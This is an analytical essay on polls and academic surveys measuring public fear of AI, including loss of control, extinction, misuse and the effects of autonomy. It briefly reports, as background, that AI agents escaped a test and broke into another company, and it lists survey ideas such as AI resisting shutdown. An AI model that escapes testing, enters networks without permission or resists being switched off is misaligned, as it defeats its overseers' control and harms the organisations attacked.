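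The smaller gap, between Quinnipiac and Politico, could be due to how many people gave no opinion. Only 2% gave no answer on survival in the Quinnipiac poll, while about 15% seem to have given none in the Politico poll. Among those who did answer, 74% were concerned in the Quinnipiac poll (73 ÷ 98) and 74% saw at least a moderate risk in the Politico poll (63 ÷ 85). Online questionnaires often show a "don't know" button, whereas telephone respondents normally have to volunteer that answer. Some people who pressed the button might have told an interviewer they were "somewhat concerned". The exact match is partly luck, since the two questions ask about different things, but the 10-point gap need not reflect any difference in belief.

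The choice of population probably matters less. The Argument polled registered voters, and the others polled adults. If registered voters are three-quarters of all adults and 27% of them expect extinction, then 51% of the remaining adults, nearly twice the rate among voters, would have to expect it for the overall figure to reach 33%. That is possible, but the difference between "likely" and "high risk" is a simpler explanation. So is the date, since The Argument's poll took place before the Hugging Face break-in.

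Support for slowing AI development can depend heavily on which answers a poll offers. The Blaze reports that 48% in the Politico poll wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know. Less than two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who would pick "pause" over "continue" evidently prefer a milder option when one is available. The wording also differs, but the lack of a middle option in the Politico poll is a good explanation for most of the 18-point gap between the 48% and 30% results.

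### What would take an experiment

The published polls differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference in wording affects the results. Quinnipiac polled by telephone, asked about concern, and used the words "could potentially threaten". The October pollsters used a panel, asked about the size of a risk, and listed extinction alongside hacking and job losses. Respondents who have just called hacking a high risk may choose a weaker word for extinction because it seems more remote, so the October figure might have been higher if extinction had been the only item.

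An experiment would give different versions of the question to randomly chosen parts of one sample. Suppose a pollster has 2,000 respondents and wants to test three changes:

- asking about a threat to "human survival" or about "human extinction"
- asking whether AI "could" cause it or "will" cause it
- asking the question alone or after a question about hacking

The three changes make eight combinations, with 250 respondents for each. To find the effect of "could", the pollster compares all 1,000 people who saw that word with all 1,000 who saw "will". The other two changes are spread evenly across both groups, so their effects cancel out. All three comparisons use the same 2,000 people, and each has a margin of error of about ±4.4 points before accounting for weighting. Effects of 10 points or more would be easy to see.

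Measuring the difference between concern and perceived likelihood takes more than giving half the sample a scale of concern and the other half a scale of risk, because the two scales use different words. The pollster could also ask everyone to state the chance as a percentage. If people who say "very concerned" typically give a 5% chance and people who say "high risk" typically give 40%, we would know that the two answers express different beliefs, and roughly how different. People are not very good at stating small probabilities, but rough numbers would be better than guessing.

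Measuring how telephone interviewing affects answers would require randomly assigning people to a call or a web form, but no experiment can now measure the effect of the polls' different dates. The Politico interviews began the day after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the October poll came four weeks later. Some of the difference in their results may be due to alarm fading over those four weeks.

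### Films and the week's news

These polls may partly measure what people have recently seen on a screen. In March, 34% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they knew just some things about AI, and 19% said hardly anything. People who know little about a subject have to answer with whatever comes to mind. When the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, he mentioned *The Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said that "people relate to that".

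Theusch's main worry about AI, though, is losing his job to self-driving trucks, rather than the danger he saw in the film. He is only one man, but the polls show a similar pattern. Quinnipiac and CBS both found that people fear criminals with chatbots more than machines that act alone. If films were the main influence, we would expect the reverse, since few blockbusters are about phishing. Extinction, the most cinematic item in the October list, came last, 40 points behind hacking.

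Respondents therefore do not call every danger serious, but their ranking is weak evidence that their level of fear is right. For example, films might raise the share who see a high risk of extinction from 15% to 33%, and extinction would still rank last. To rule that out, a poll would need to compare people who have seen such films with otherwise similar people who have not, or show a film clip to a random half of respondents before asking the question.

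The news is a more plausible influence than films, because the September polls followed a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and public warnings from the heads of AI companies. But much of the worry predates those events. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives was 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September, even though the Hugging Face break-in happened in between.

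These questions are about AI in general, so they cannot show that fear of losing control also stayed level. Someone could think AI is no worse for daily life than it was in March and still have become afraid of agents since then. The Argument's poll is more relevant because it included a question about extinction. In that poll, taken before the break-in, 27% of respondents thought extinction was likely, so at least part of the fear did not depend on the summer's events.

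YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides some evidence against both versions of the objection. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. The figure for liberals has since risen to 61%, while conservatives are at 44%. Both groups could watch the same films and hear about the break-in, so something else must explain why only liberals became more worried, perhaps differences in the news they follow or in how their politicians talk about AI.

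Respondents also don't seem to be repeating what AI companies tell them. According to Quinnipiac, 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. At least 47% must therefore both distrust the leaders and share the concern about survival that some of them have voiced. Landymore reports that 26% in the Politico poll thought the leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. Distrust might even add to the fear, because people who think the companies are careless have more reason to expect them to lose control of what they build.

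An answer that reflects the news can still be reasonable. AI agents did escape a test and break into another company, and people who became more worried when they heard about it were learning from evidence. The objection is stronger against people who concluded from one break-in that extinction is nearly certain, because the event doesn't support that conclusion.

A better reason to doubt the answers is that they seem to have little effect on people's priorities. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain notes that exactly 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Since 27% thought extinction likely in all, about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of the rest (4 ÷ 73). Because these figures are rounded, the two groups may not differ at all.

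Jain's title says these voters "don't care", but there are other explanations. The extinction question sets no date, and a voter who expects extinction in 300 years can sensibly care more about the price of food. Others may feel helpless. Theusch told the Associated Press that he had no way to control what happens. Still, if a quarter of voters firmly expected AI to kill everyone within their children's lifetimes, more of them would surely have put it in their top two. Many of the 27% were probably expressing a vague sense that AI could end badly.

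The dangers people choose also depend on which ones a pollster offers. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult US citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war drew 55%, climate change 34% and a pandemic 26%. Respondents worried about AI had to weigh it against dangers such as nuclear war, whereas Quinnipiac asks about AI alone. A poll that asked both kinds of question could show how many people who are "very concerned" about AI also name it among the most likely causes of extinction.

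Polls from other countries would help test the influence of the news, because people around the world see many of the same films but follow different news. Newspapers in Russia and Pakistan covered the Politico poll, but all its respondents were American. YouGov's late-September question about confidence in AI companies is the closest British one, but it measures trust and combines loss of control with misuse, so it can't be compared with the American figures. A pollster would learn much more by asking a British or Indian sample Quinnipiac's two questions, in the same words and the same week.

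## Academic questionnaires that measure perceived threat

Kwasek, Kocot and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Faces of Artificial Intelligence in the Conditions of the Knowledge-Based Economy*, asked 956 students at three Polish universities about AI "taking control of telecommunication and information systems". The students answered in January 2024, choosing from five options that ran from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". A majority, 56%, chose "rather yes" or "definitely yes". They judged five other possible consequences of AI in the same way:

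| AI... | Yes (rather or definitely) | Of whom "definitely yes" | No opinion | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control of telecommunication and information systems | 56% | 16% | 14% | 30% |
| Leading to mass unemployment | 54% | 19% | 12% | 34% |
| Corrupting science and art | 49% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Increasing social inequalities | 44% | 11% | 23% | 33% |
| Taking power over humanity | 26% | 5% | 16% | 59% |
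| Destroying humanity | 25% | 7% | 17% | 58% |

AI controlling ICT systems drew the most yes answers, 531, but that was only 14 more than unemployment, and both unemployment and the corruption of science and art drew more "definitely yes" answers. Only 244 students said yes to AI taking power over humanity, so at least 287 students, or 30% of the sample, said yes to AI controlling ICT systems but not to AI taking power over humanity.

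It is less clear what the students imagined. Elsewhere in the article, Kwasek and colleagues write of "malicious or incorrectly programmed" AI disrupting power grids, banks and air traffic control, which covers both misuse and loss of control. A student reading only the short item could also have pictured a telephone company deliberately letting AI run its network. Kwasek and colleagues call the answers "concerns", but "definitely yes" sounds more like a prediction, which a student could make without being worried.

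The article also claims that the fears go together, citing a correlation of 0.95 between the answers on ICT systems and those on unemployment. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, so 0.95 would be remarkably high for two survey answers. But the totals alone reproduce the figure to within a hundredth when paired by answer option. For "definitely not", the pair is 112 students on ICT systems and 114 on unemployment; for "rather not", it is 177 and 212, and so on through the five options. This calculation has five data points, one for each option, when it should have 956. It shows only that the two questions drew a similar spread of answers, which could happen even if mostly different students held each fear. Going by the totals, anywhere from 92 to 517 students could have said yes to both.

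### The Threats of Artificial Intelligence scale

The Polish items each stand alone. Psychologists usually prefer a scale, because they can check whether its items measure the same belief. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, built one because they were dissatisfied with an earlier measure taken from Chapman University's survey of American fears. That measure added up people's fear of robots that make their own decisions, robots replacing workers, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work. Two people could therefore get the same score even if one feared unemployment and the other killer robots.

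Kieslich and colleagues also wanted to measure threat rather than fear. They treat a perceived threat as a judgement that something could cause harm, and fear as an emotion that may follow from it. They draw on a theory from research into health warnings, in which people first judge how severe a danger is and how exposed they are to it, and then whether they can cope. People who see a serious threat become afraid and avoid the subject if they see no way of coping, but look for information or take precautions if they think they can deal with it. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for the full theory is mixed, but the distinction is useful because a bank customer who watches her accounts carefully may consider AI-assisted theft a serious threat without being frightened of it.

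The scale measures how threatening people find four functions of AI: recognising something, predicting how it will develop, recommending an action, and deciding on the action itself. An earlier version also separated perceiving from identifying, but 304 people in a pre-test could not tell them apart, so the researchers merged them. The twelve items, three for each function, each have a blank for the setting. For example, respondents rate how threatening they find computer applications of AI that "recommend a medical treatment". Answers range from 1 ("non-threatening") to 5 ("very threatening").

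In the autumn of 2019, 891 members of a German online panel gave usable answers. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of three settings: loans, job recruitment or medical treatment. Averaging the three items for each function gives these results:

| What the AI does | Loans | Job recruitment | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Predicts | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
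| Recommends | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Decides | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

People were fairly relaxed about an AI system that detects disease and uneasy about one that assesses job applicants. The setting mattered much less when the AI made the decision, and all three averages were then near 4 or above. The biggest increase was in medicine, where the average was about 1.5 points higher when the AI decided on a treatment than when it recommended one. Kieslich and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for later studies to test, that people dislike losing their autonomy.

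### How the researchers tested the scale

One test was whether the three items for each function give consistent answers. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items, *k*, and, in its standardised form, on the average correlation between them, *r*:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

An alpha of 1 would mean perfect consistency, and researchers generally want at least 0.7. The values here ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, which for three items implies average correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. These values are good but unsurprising, because the items for each function are close to synonyms. For example, the three on recommendation ask about AI that recommends, proposes or suggests an action.

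The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether a proposed grouping of items can account for the correlations among all the answers. Four separate functions fitted well, so respondents distinguished between them rather than expressing one overall feeling about AI in all twelve answers. The researchers also checked whether the items worked the same way in all three settings, since otherwise the average for loans could not be compared with the average for medicine. The items mostly did, but one decision-making item did not, so the researchers allowed it to differ between settings. In the loans group, two of the recognition items also overlapped with prediction.

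The last test was whether perceived threat predicts fear, which respondents reported by rating how afraid, frightened and anxious they felt about AI in their setting. A one-point rise in the perceived threat from any one function went with about 0.19 points more fear, so someone who rated all four functions a point higher would be expected to report about 0.74 points more. This supports the idea that threat and fear are related but different. It doesn't show that threat causes fear, since people answered both sets of questions in the same sitting and an already frightened person may rate everything as more threatening.

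### What the scale leaves out about security

None of the twelve items mentions hacking, stolen data or AI that escapes control. In every item, the AI does the job somebody gave it. A respondent who rates "decide on a medical treatment" as very threatening is objecting to a hospital's choice to delegate the decision, which is closer to a fear of depending on AI than to a fear of AI that defies its operators.

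A researcher could still adapt the template to security by filling its blanks with "weak points in a company's network" and "a break-in". The recommendation items would describe an AI system that advises a human hacker, and the decision-making items one that chooses its own targets. Comparing the two scores would separate misuse from autonomous hacking far better than the October 2026 poll's item on "AI hacking secure computer systems" did. But the template has no items on whether the AI disobeys people. An AI agent that a criminal lets loose and one that breaks out of a test both "decide on a break-in", although only the second has escaped human control.

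Like the poll questions about "high risk", the scale also fails to separate how likely a harm is from how bad it would be.

### Perception maps

In *What does the public think about artificial intelligence?*, Brauner, Hick and colleagues (2023) at RWTH Aachen University in Germany showed 122 people 38 short statements about what AI will do. Respondents rated separately how likely each development was and whether it would be good or bad. The researchers averaged the ratings and plotted each statement on a chart, with likelihood increasing from left to right and desirability from bottom to top. Developments that people want and expect are at the top right, those they want but do not expect are at the top left, and those they expect and dislike are at the bottom right.

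Of the 38 statements, the one that AI will "be hackable" had the highest likelihood score, +60.7%, and the lowest rating for how good it would be, −79.2%. Scores run from −100% to +100%, with zero as the midpoint.

These scores are rescaled answers, not percentages of people. Respondents had four answer options on each scale, which we can number from 1 to 4. To place the answers on the map, a researcher subtracts the midpoint, 2.5, and divides by 1.5, so that 1 becomes −100%, 2 becomes −33%, 3 becomes +33% and 4 becomes +100%.

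Suppose that when the 122 people rated how likely AI is to be hackable, 71 chose 4, 32 chose 3, 17 chose 2 and 2 chose 1. The ratings total 416 and average 3.41, and (3.41 − 2.5) / 1.5 gives +60.7%. Suppose also that when they rated whether this would be good, 1 person chose 4, 8 chose 3, 19 chose 2 and 94 chose 1. These ratings total 160 and average 1.31, which the same formula converts to −79.2%. The statement's point is therefore plotted 60.7 to the right of the centre and 79.2 below it.

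The counts in this example are invented, but they must be close to the real ones. *What does the public think about artificial intelligence?* also gives the standard deviation of each score, which measures how widely the answers were spread, and only a few sets of answers match both the average and the spread. In those sets, between 81% and 93% of respondents chose one of the two "likely" options, and between 75% and 78% chose the worst possible rating. Readers can compare these percentages with the results of an ordinary poll.

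The statement is only that someone could hack AI, as in EY's question about AI systems being breached, and does not mention AI hacking anything else. The article's summary describes the result more broadly, as a fear of "cybersecurity threats". Almost any software can be hacked, so people can rate this possibility as very likely without expecting a serious attack.

Its place at the bottom of the map is also less certain than its place at the far right. The statement that AI will "control and guide our private life" scored −76.0%, and a 3-point difference among 122 people could easily be due to chance. The two statements differ greatly in rated likelihood, however, because people were almost evenly divided on whether AI will control private life (−2.7%).

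### Criminals and loss of control on the larger map

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the exercise with 1,100 people recruited from an online pool to match the German population on age, gender, education and other characteristics. They expanded the list to 71 statements about the next ten years. To limit fatigue, they showed each person a random 15, which gave roughly 230 ratings per statement. Respondents used six-point scales and also rated each development's usefulness and its risk to them personally.

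The new list has no statement about AI being hackable, so the larger survey cannot confirm the most striking result of the smaller one. It does have several on misuse, personal information and control:

| "In 10 years, AI..." | Likelihood | Personal risk | Good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +67.7% | +68.4% | −66.1% |
| supervises our private life | +55.6% | +67.1% | −50.6% |
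| knows everything about me | +43.8% | +60.8% | −47.0% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1% | +57.2% | −45.8% |
| considers humans as a threat | −11.6% | +39.3% | −42.8% |
| destroys humanity | −19.8% | +42.3% | −43.4% |

Of all 71 statements, misuse by criminals had the highest personal risk rating and the worst good-or-bad rating. It ranked second on likelihood, about a point behind self-driving cars. Misuse scored about 50 points higher than loss of control on likelihood, but only about 20 points worse on the good-or-bad rating. The American polls that found more worry about human misuse than about AI acting alone may therefore reflect how likely people think each outcome is more than how bad they think it would be.

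The score of +18.1% for loss of control is an average of answers ranging from "will not happen" to "will happen", not an estimated 18% chance that it will happen. Nearly everyone could have leaned slightly towards "will happen", or 59% could have been certain it would happen and 41% certain it would not. Answers varied widely across the survey as a whole, so real disagreement is more likely than a mild suspicion shared by most people.

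Respondents gave AI destroying humanity about the same good-or-bad rating as AI escaping human control. They also rated its personal risk much lower than that of AI supervising private life, although extinction would harm them more. They probably gave a lower risk score to something they did not expect to happen, or did not take the idea seriously, so the score does not measure severity alone, even in a survey designed to separate risk from expectation.

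The ratings for two statements about personal data also seem inconsistent. AI "knows everything about me" scored +43.8% for likelihood, while "knows my secrets" scored only +18.2%. An AI that knew everything about someone would also know their secrets, so people should rate the second statement as at least as likely. The margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so chance doesn't explain a gap of 26. People may have read "everything" as a loose complaint about data collection and "secrets" as something specific that they had never typed into a computer. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their approach captures quick impressions rather than careful assessments.

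They defend it partly by pointing to a weakness of scales like the TAI. When items use similar words, answers may agree because of the wording, and a survey can end up measuring language as much as belief. Seventy-one statements on very different subjects are less prone to that problem, but each subject gets only one statement, so no other item can offset an ambiguous phrase.

Across the 71 statements, how likely people thought a development was had almost no correlation (0.05) with how good or bad they thought it was. A poll question about how much people dislike an outcome is therefore a poor substitute for asking whether they expect it. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the variation in the good-or-bad ratings, and benefit had the larger effect.

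The survey also asked people to choose the most important aim for governing AI. Human control and supervision came first with 45.3%, followed by transparency with 13.0% and data protection with 11.7%. Only 4.7% chose "robustness and security", even though criminal misuse was the development people disliked most. Some may have assumed that human control would cover security, and others may not have understood the technical term "robustness". The survey could therefore be used to support opposite claims about how much Germans care about AI security, depending on whether someone quotes the 4.7% or the ratings of criminal misuse.

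### One item about AI taking control

General attitude scales sometimes include loss of control. *Frequency and Percentage of Responses for Each Question* lists the answers of 393 people to 20 general statements about AI and five about health care. Of these people, 54% agreed or strongly agreed with the general statement "Artificial Intelligence might take control of people", 22% were neutral, and 23% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

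It would be easy to report that most of these people fear an AI takeover. But "might" asks only about possibility, and someone could agree because of addictive apps or workplace monitoring. The same people also gave quite different answers to the other negative statements:

| Statement | Agree or strongly agree |
|---|---|
| Organisations use AI unethically | 57% |
| AI might take control of people | 54% |
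| AI systems make many errors | 53% |
| AI is used to spy on people | 52% |
| AI is dangerous | 43% |
| People like me will suffer if AI is used more and more | 36% |
| I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of AI | 32% |
| I find AI sinister | 32% |

The sample seems fearful if judged by the item on control, but not if judged by the item on "sinister". Scoring every answer from 1 to 5 and averaging the eight items gives 3.24, slightly on the negative side of neutral. That average describes the general attitude better than a single item does, but it describes beliefs about control less well. Three-quarters of respondents also agreed with the positive statement that AI is exciting, so at least 29% must have agreed both with that and with the statement that it might take control of people. Some of that overlap may come from the tendency to agree with any statement.

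Using several items also reduces random error. A respondent may misread a statement or have just heard a news story about spying. Such accidents raise some answers and lower others, so averaging partly cancels them. If any two items on a scale correlate at 0.3, which is modest but common, one item alone has a reliability of about 0.3. By the formula for alpha, eight such items together have a reliability of 8 × 0.3 / (1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 0.77.

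Averaging questionnaire items works only if they measure the same thing. Combining the item on control with the one on errors gives a more reliable measure of dislike of AI, but not a better measure of whether people expect to lose control of it. To measure that expectation better, a researcher would need several items on control alone, such as whether AI systems will ignore instructions, resist being switched off or enter networks without permission.

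### Students, volunteers and distant strangers

Most of these samples represent the whole population poorly. Three-quarters of the Polish students were 25 or younger, and 82% of the panel that tested the TAI scale had the highest German school qualification. The 122 people surveyed for the first perception map had received a link by email, messaging service or social network, and two-thirds were women. Random assignment makes the groups that rated each setting comparable, so a panel of well-educated volunteers can show that AI seems more threatening in recruitment than in medicine, but not how threatened Germans feel on average.

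Majerek, Piega and Rzewucka (2025) measured the sense of threat from AI among 310 people in Poland, whom they describe as a random sample. If that is right, the sample is a better guide to Polish opinion than the 956 students, because surveying more students only makes the estimate of students' views more precise.

Several statements appear on both German maps in nearly the same words, and respondents to the larger survey usually gave them milder ratings for how good or bad they are. AI making society lazy went from −60.7% to −35.7%, the influence of an elite from −65.6% to −39.7%, and the promotion of innovation from +49.7% to +16.3%. The answer scales also changed, so the sample may not be the only cause. Still, "be hackable" might well have scored less negatively than −79.2% with a representative sample.

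Answers also depend on whose risk people are asked to rate. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* reports on an SWPS University survey of a representative sample of Poles. Perceived risk from AI rose steadily as the person at risk became more distant, from "you and your close ones" to someone in the same city, then to a citizen, and finally to "a person in the world". The German ratings follow the same pattern. On the 2024 map, people thought it likely that AI will destroy many jobs (+45.7%) and unlikely that it will threaten their own professional future (−17.8%).

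Kieslich and colleagues set out to measure threats to the respondents themselves with the TAI scale, but they ask only how threatening an application is, without saying to whom. A retired person rating AI in job recruitment must be thinking of somebody else. The Polish item on ICT systems has the same problem, since a student could be thinking of the national grid or her own phone.

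## What makes people more or less worried

Americans who think AI can operate without human help tend to worry more about what it will do to society. In an online survey of 300 people, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (*Suspicious of AI?*, 2025) found a correlation of 0.28 between the two beliefs. This means that how autonomous people think AI is accounts for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in how threatening to society they find it.

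The correlation doesn't show which comes first. Thinking of AI as autonomous may make people worry, but worried people may be quicker to believe that AI is autonomous. Enthusiasm for science fiction could also encourage both. An experiment can separate these explanations because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads, but experiments are fairly rare in this field. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments.

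### Autonomy and suspicion

Zhao and colleagues mainly studied conspiracy beliefs. In their first study, respondents rated ten statements, five about conspiracies by people (for example, that governments and corporations use AI to monitor everyone) and five about conspiracies by AI itself (for example, that AI collects information in order to control humanity). The average rating was 3.17 on a scale from 1 to 7, or mild disagreement.

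People who saw AI as more autonomous tended to believe these theories more (correlation 0.32). Those who thought AI's interests matched those of its users, which psychologists call interdependence, tended to believe them less (−0.19). Belief had no detectable correlation with how intelligent people thought AI was (0.09) or how easy they thought its decisions were to understand (0.00).

Agreement with accusations against people had a correlation of 0.78 with agreement with accusations against AI, so the researchers averaged the two. The resulting scale therefore can't separate fear of misuse from fear of losing control. People who distrust AI may also distrust everyone involved with it, though a tendency to agree with any statement probably contributes to the correlation. Some of the accusations are also fairly plausible. Someone who agrees that governments use AI for surveillance may have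 read about facial recognition.

### Knowledge, use and trust

In *AI competence and sentiment*, Lāma and Lastovska (2025) surveyed 1,713 people in Latvia in July and August 2024, nine in ten of them public-sector employees. People who felt more competent with AI tended to have more trust in the information AI generates (correlation 0.361). Respondents rated their competence from 0 (never having heard of suitable tools) to 6 (improving tools or building them into other systems), and their trust from 1 to 4.

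Practice may build trust, but people who trust AI also have more reason to practise. Age probably also explains some of the correlation between competence and trust. Respondents under 30 trusted AI more than those aged 60 to 74 and averaged higher for competence (4.16 versus 3.05).

People who trust AI's answers may still worry about security. An accountant, for example, may trust a chatbot's summary of a contract and still expect criminals to use the same chatbot. The closest thing to a measure of worry in the Latvian data is the tone of 354 comments that respondents wrote at the end of the questionnaire. Lāma and Lastovska scored the comments with software that looks for positive and negative words, and found almost no correlation between tone and competence (0.033). The method is crude, since it may count a comment such as "Trust, but verify" as positive because it contains the word "trust".

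Trust averaged 2.38 among Lāma and Lastovska's respondents, below the scale's midpoint of 2.5, and more than half leaned towards distrust, although the researchers describe trust as relatively high. Of the passages they coded by theme in the comments, 41% were about the need to check what AI produces and 13% were about concerns over human intelligence, ethics and control. One commenter expected realistic fake photos, video and audio to "be used for real crimes".

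The respondents were not representative of Latvians in general. The researchers emailed 11,302 public employees and about 14% took part, and people interested in AI were presumably more likely to reply. Of the final sample, 82% were women and 91% had higher education.

### Differences between countries

Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, asked 10,005 people in eight countries what feelings or emotions came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence". The respondents answered in their own words in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Coders then sorted the answers into groups, and one answer could belong to several:

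| Country | Worrying | Exciting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33% | 14% | 9% |
| Australia | 31% | 17% | 9% |
| France | 31% | 10% | 11% |
| United States | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 14% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 19% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 11% |
| India | 9% | 36% | 18% |

People who express little worry about AI may still be unenthusiastic about it or expect some harm. South Koreans expressed little worry and even less excitement, and they often mentioned ordinary conveniences such as home automation. In every country except India, at least half of respondents thought AI would leave them with less privacy. This includes Nigeria, where only 11% had volunteered anything worrying.

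Some of the gaps may be due to the samples. All eight came from online panels, which in poorer countries overrepresent people in cities. The Indian respondents were 70% male and averaged 30 years old, and Kelley and colleagues warn that people on Indian panels are known for giving answers they think will look good.

A more recent survey found a similar divide. Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025), in *Ipsos Global Survey*, report that three-quarters of respondents in the Middle East and Africa trust AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe. The survey ran online in 16 economies between 21 February and 7 March 2025, according to its slides, *Click, Trust, Rule* (2025). Almost four in ten respondents overall expected AI to compromise their personal privacy, compared with 46% in Europe and 51% in North America.

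People in countries with high trust in AI can still worry that their data will be compromised. In India, Kenya and South Africa, nearly everyone was worried about how others handle their data. Support for government regulation of AI was strongest in Africa and the Middle East, where trust in AI was also highest.

Hampson and colleagues suggest that people in emerging economies associate AI with better access to health care and financial services, while people in rich countries associate it with lost jobs, bias and disinformation. That is plausible, and Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), which covers 30 countries, also links excitement about AI to people's economic outlook. But countries also differ in population age, news coverage and experience of government, so comparing national averages can't show which of these factors matters.

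### Experiments on autonomy

Zhao and colleagues went on to test autonomy directly, in three experiments with 1,597 people. Participants read about an imaginary AI system, either a shopping assistant called ShopWise or a banking assistant called ChatBanker. At random, half read that the system worked without instructions or information from users, and the other half read that it needed them. The researchers also varied, independently, whether the system served its users' interests or those of the company behind it. Participants then answered questions about the system on scales from 1 to 7. Each cell below gives the average for low autonomy and then for high autonomy:

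| Experiment | How autonomous the system seemed | Conspiracy beliefs | Threat to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, US (400 people) | 3.19 → 4.63 | 2.83 → 3.74 | 2.66 → 3.31 |
| Banking, US (400) | 3.04 → 3.56 | 2.59 → 3.13 | 2.98 → 3.19 |
| Shopping, US and China (797) | 2.99 → 4.92 | 2.73 → 3.43 | 2.76 → 3.24 |

Conspiracy beliefs rose in every experiment. Participants read a randomly assigned description, so existing distrust of AI can't explain the increase. The effects were modest, explaining 3% to 9% of the variation in conspiracy beliefs, and even participants who read about the more autonomous system averaged below the midpoint of 4. Perceived threat to society rose clearly in the two shopping experiments, but the increase of 0.21 in the banking experiment could be due to chance.

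It is less certain that autonomy itself was the cause. A banking assistant that gives personalised answers without asking for any information must already have the customer's data, so the description may have made participants think of surveillance. In that experiment, conspiracy beliefs rose slightly more than perceived autonomy did, which would be surprising if autonomy were the only thing that changed. The researchers acknowledge that they used a threat to privacy to represent the threat from autonomy. None of the imaginary systems disobeyed anyone or entered a network without permission, so the experiments are better evidence of fears about personal data than of fears that AI will escape control.

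Conspiracy beliefs also depended on whose interests the system served. In the largest experiment, they averaged 3.45 when the system served its developers and 2.70 when it served its users, about as large a difference as autonomy made. A company may therefore be able to reassure customers without making its product less autonomous, if it can convince them that the product serves their interests.

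Chinese participants saw the shopping assistant as more autonomous than Americans did, but were less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about it. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of this difference to Chinese participants' lower concern about privacy. This comparison is correlational because researchers can't randomly assign nationality.

### Headlines about extinction

Some critics argue that warnings about AI destroying humanity distract people from harm that AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this at the University of Zurich with three online experiments and 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. All were volunteers from Prolific, an online recruitment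 service, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). Another read about present harms, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the writing would not be more dramatic or partisan for one group than for another.

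Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February they rated only how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed likelihood with severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they used all three measures.

In the June experiment, participants rated present harms well above existential risks on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read, but rated the impact of the two about equally. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks, but the experiments did not measure worry, and the difference was in what participants expected. The higher likelihood ratings are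 unsurprising because biased decisions and misinformation already occur.

The equal impact ratings are stranger, because human extinction would surely have a greater impact than job losses, which were among the present harms. Participants may have rated extinction lower because they did not expect it to happen, as respondents to the larger German perception map seem to have done when they rated personal risk.

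The next table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks changes that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without this correction, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
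|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, the same as if 28 in every 100 participants had moved up one point and the rest had not changed their ratings.

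They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Six of the seven changes in those ratings are increases. The only sign of distraction is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in May, which narrowly misses significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The fall did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one per category. The June estimate is +0.11, with a margin of error of about ±0.29 based on the published P value, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. The May result may still reflect a real effect, such as a different reaction among the British participants, who took part only in that experiment.

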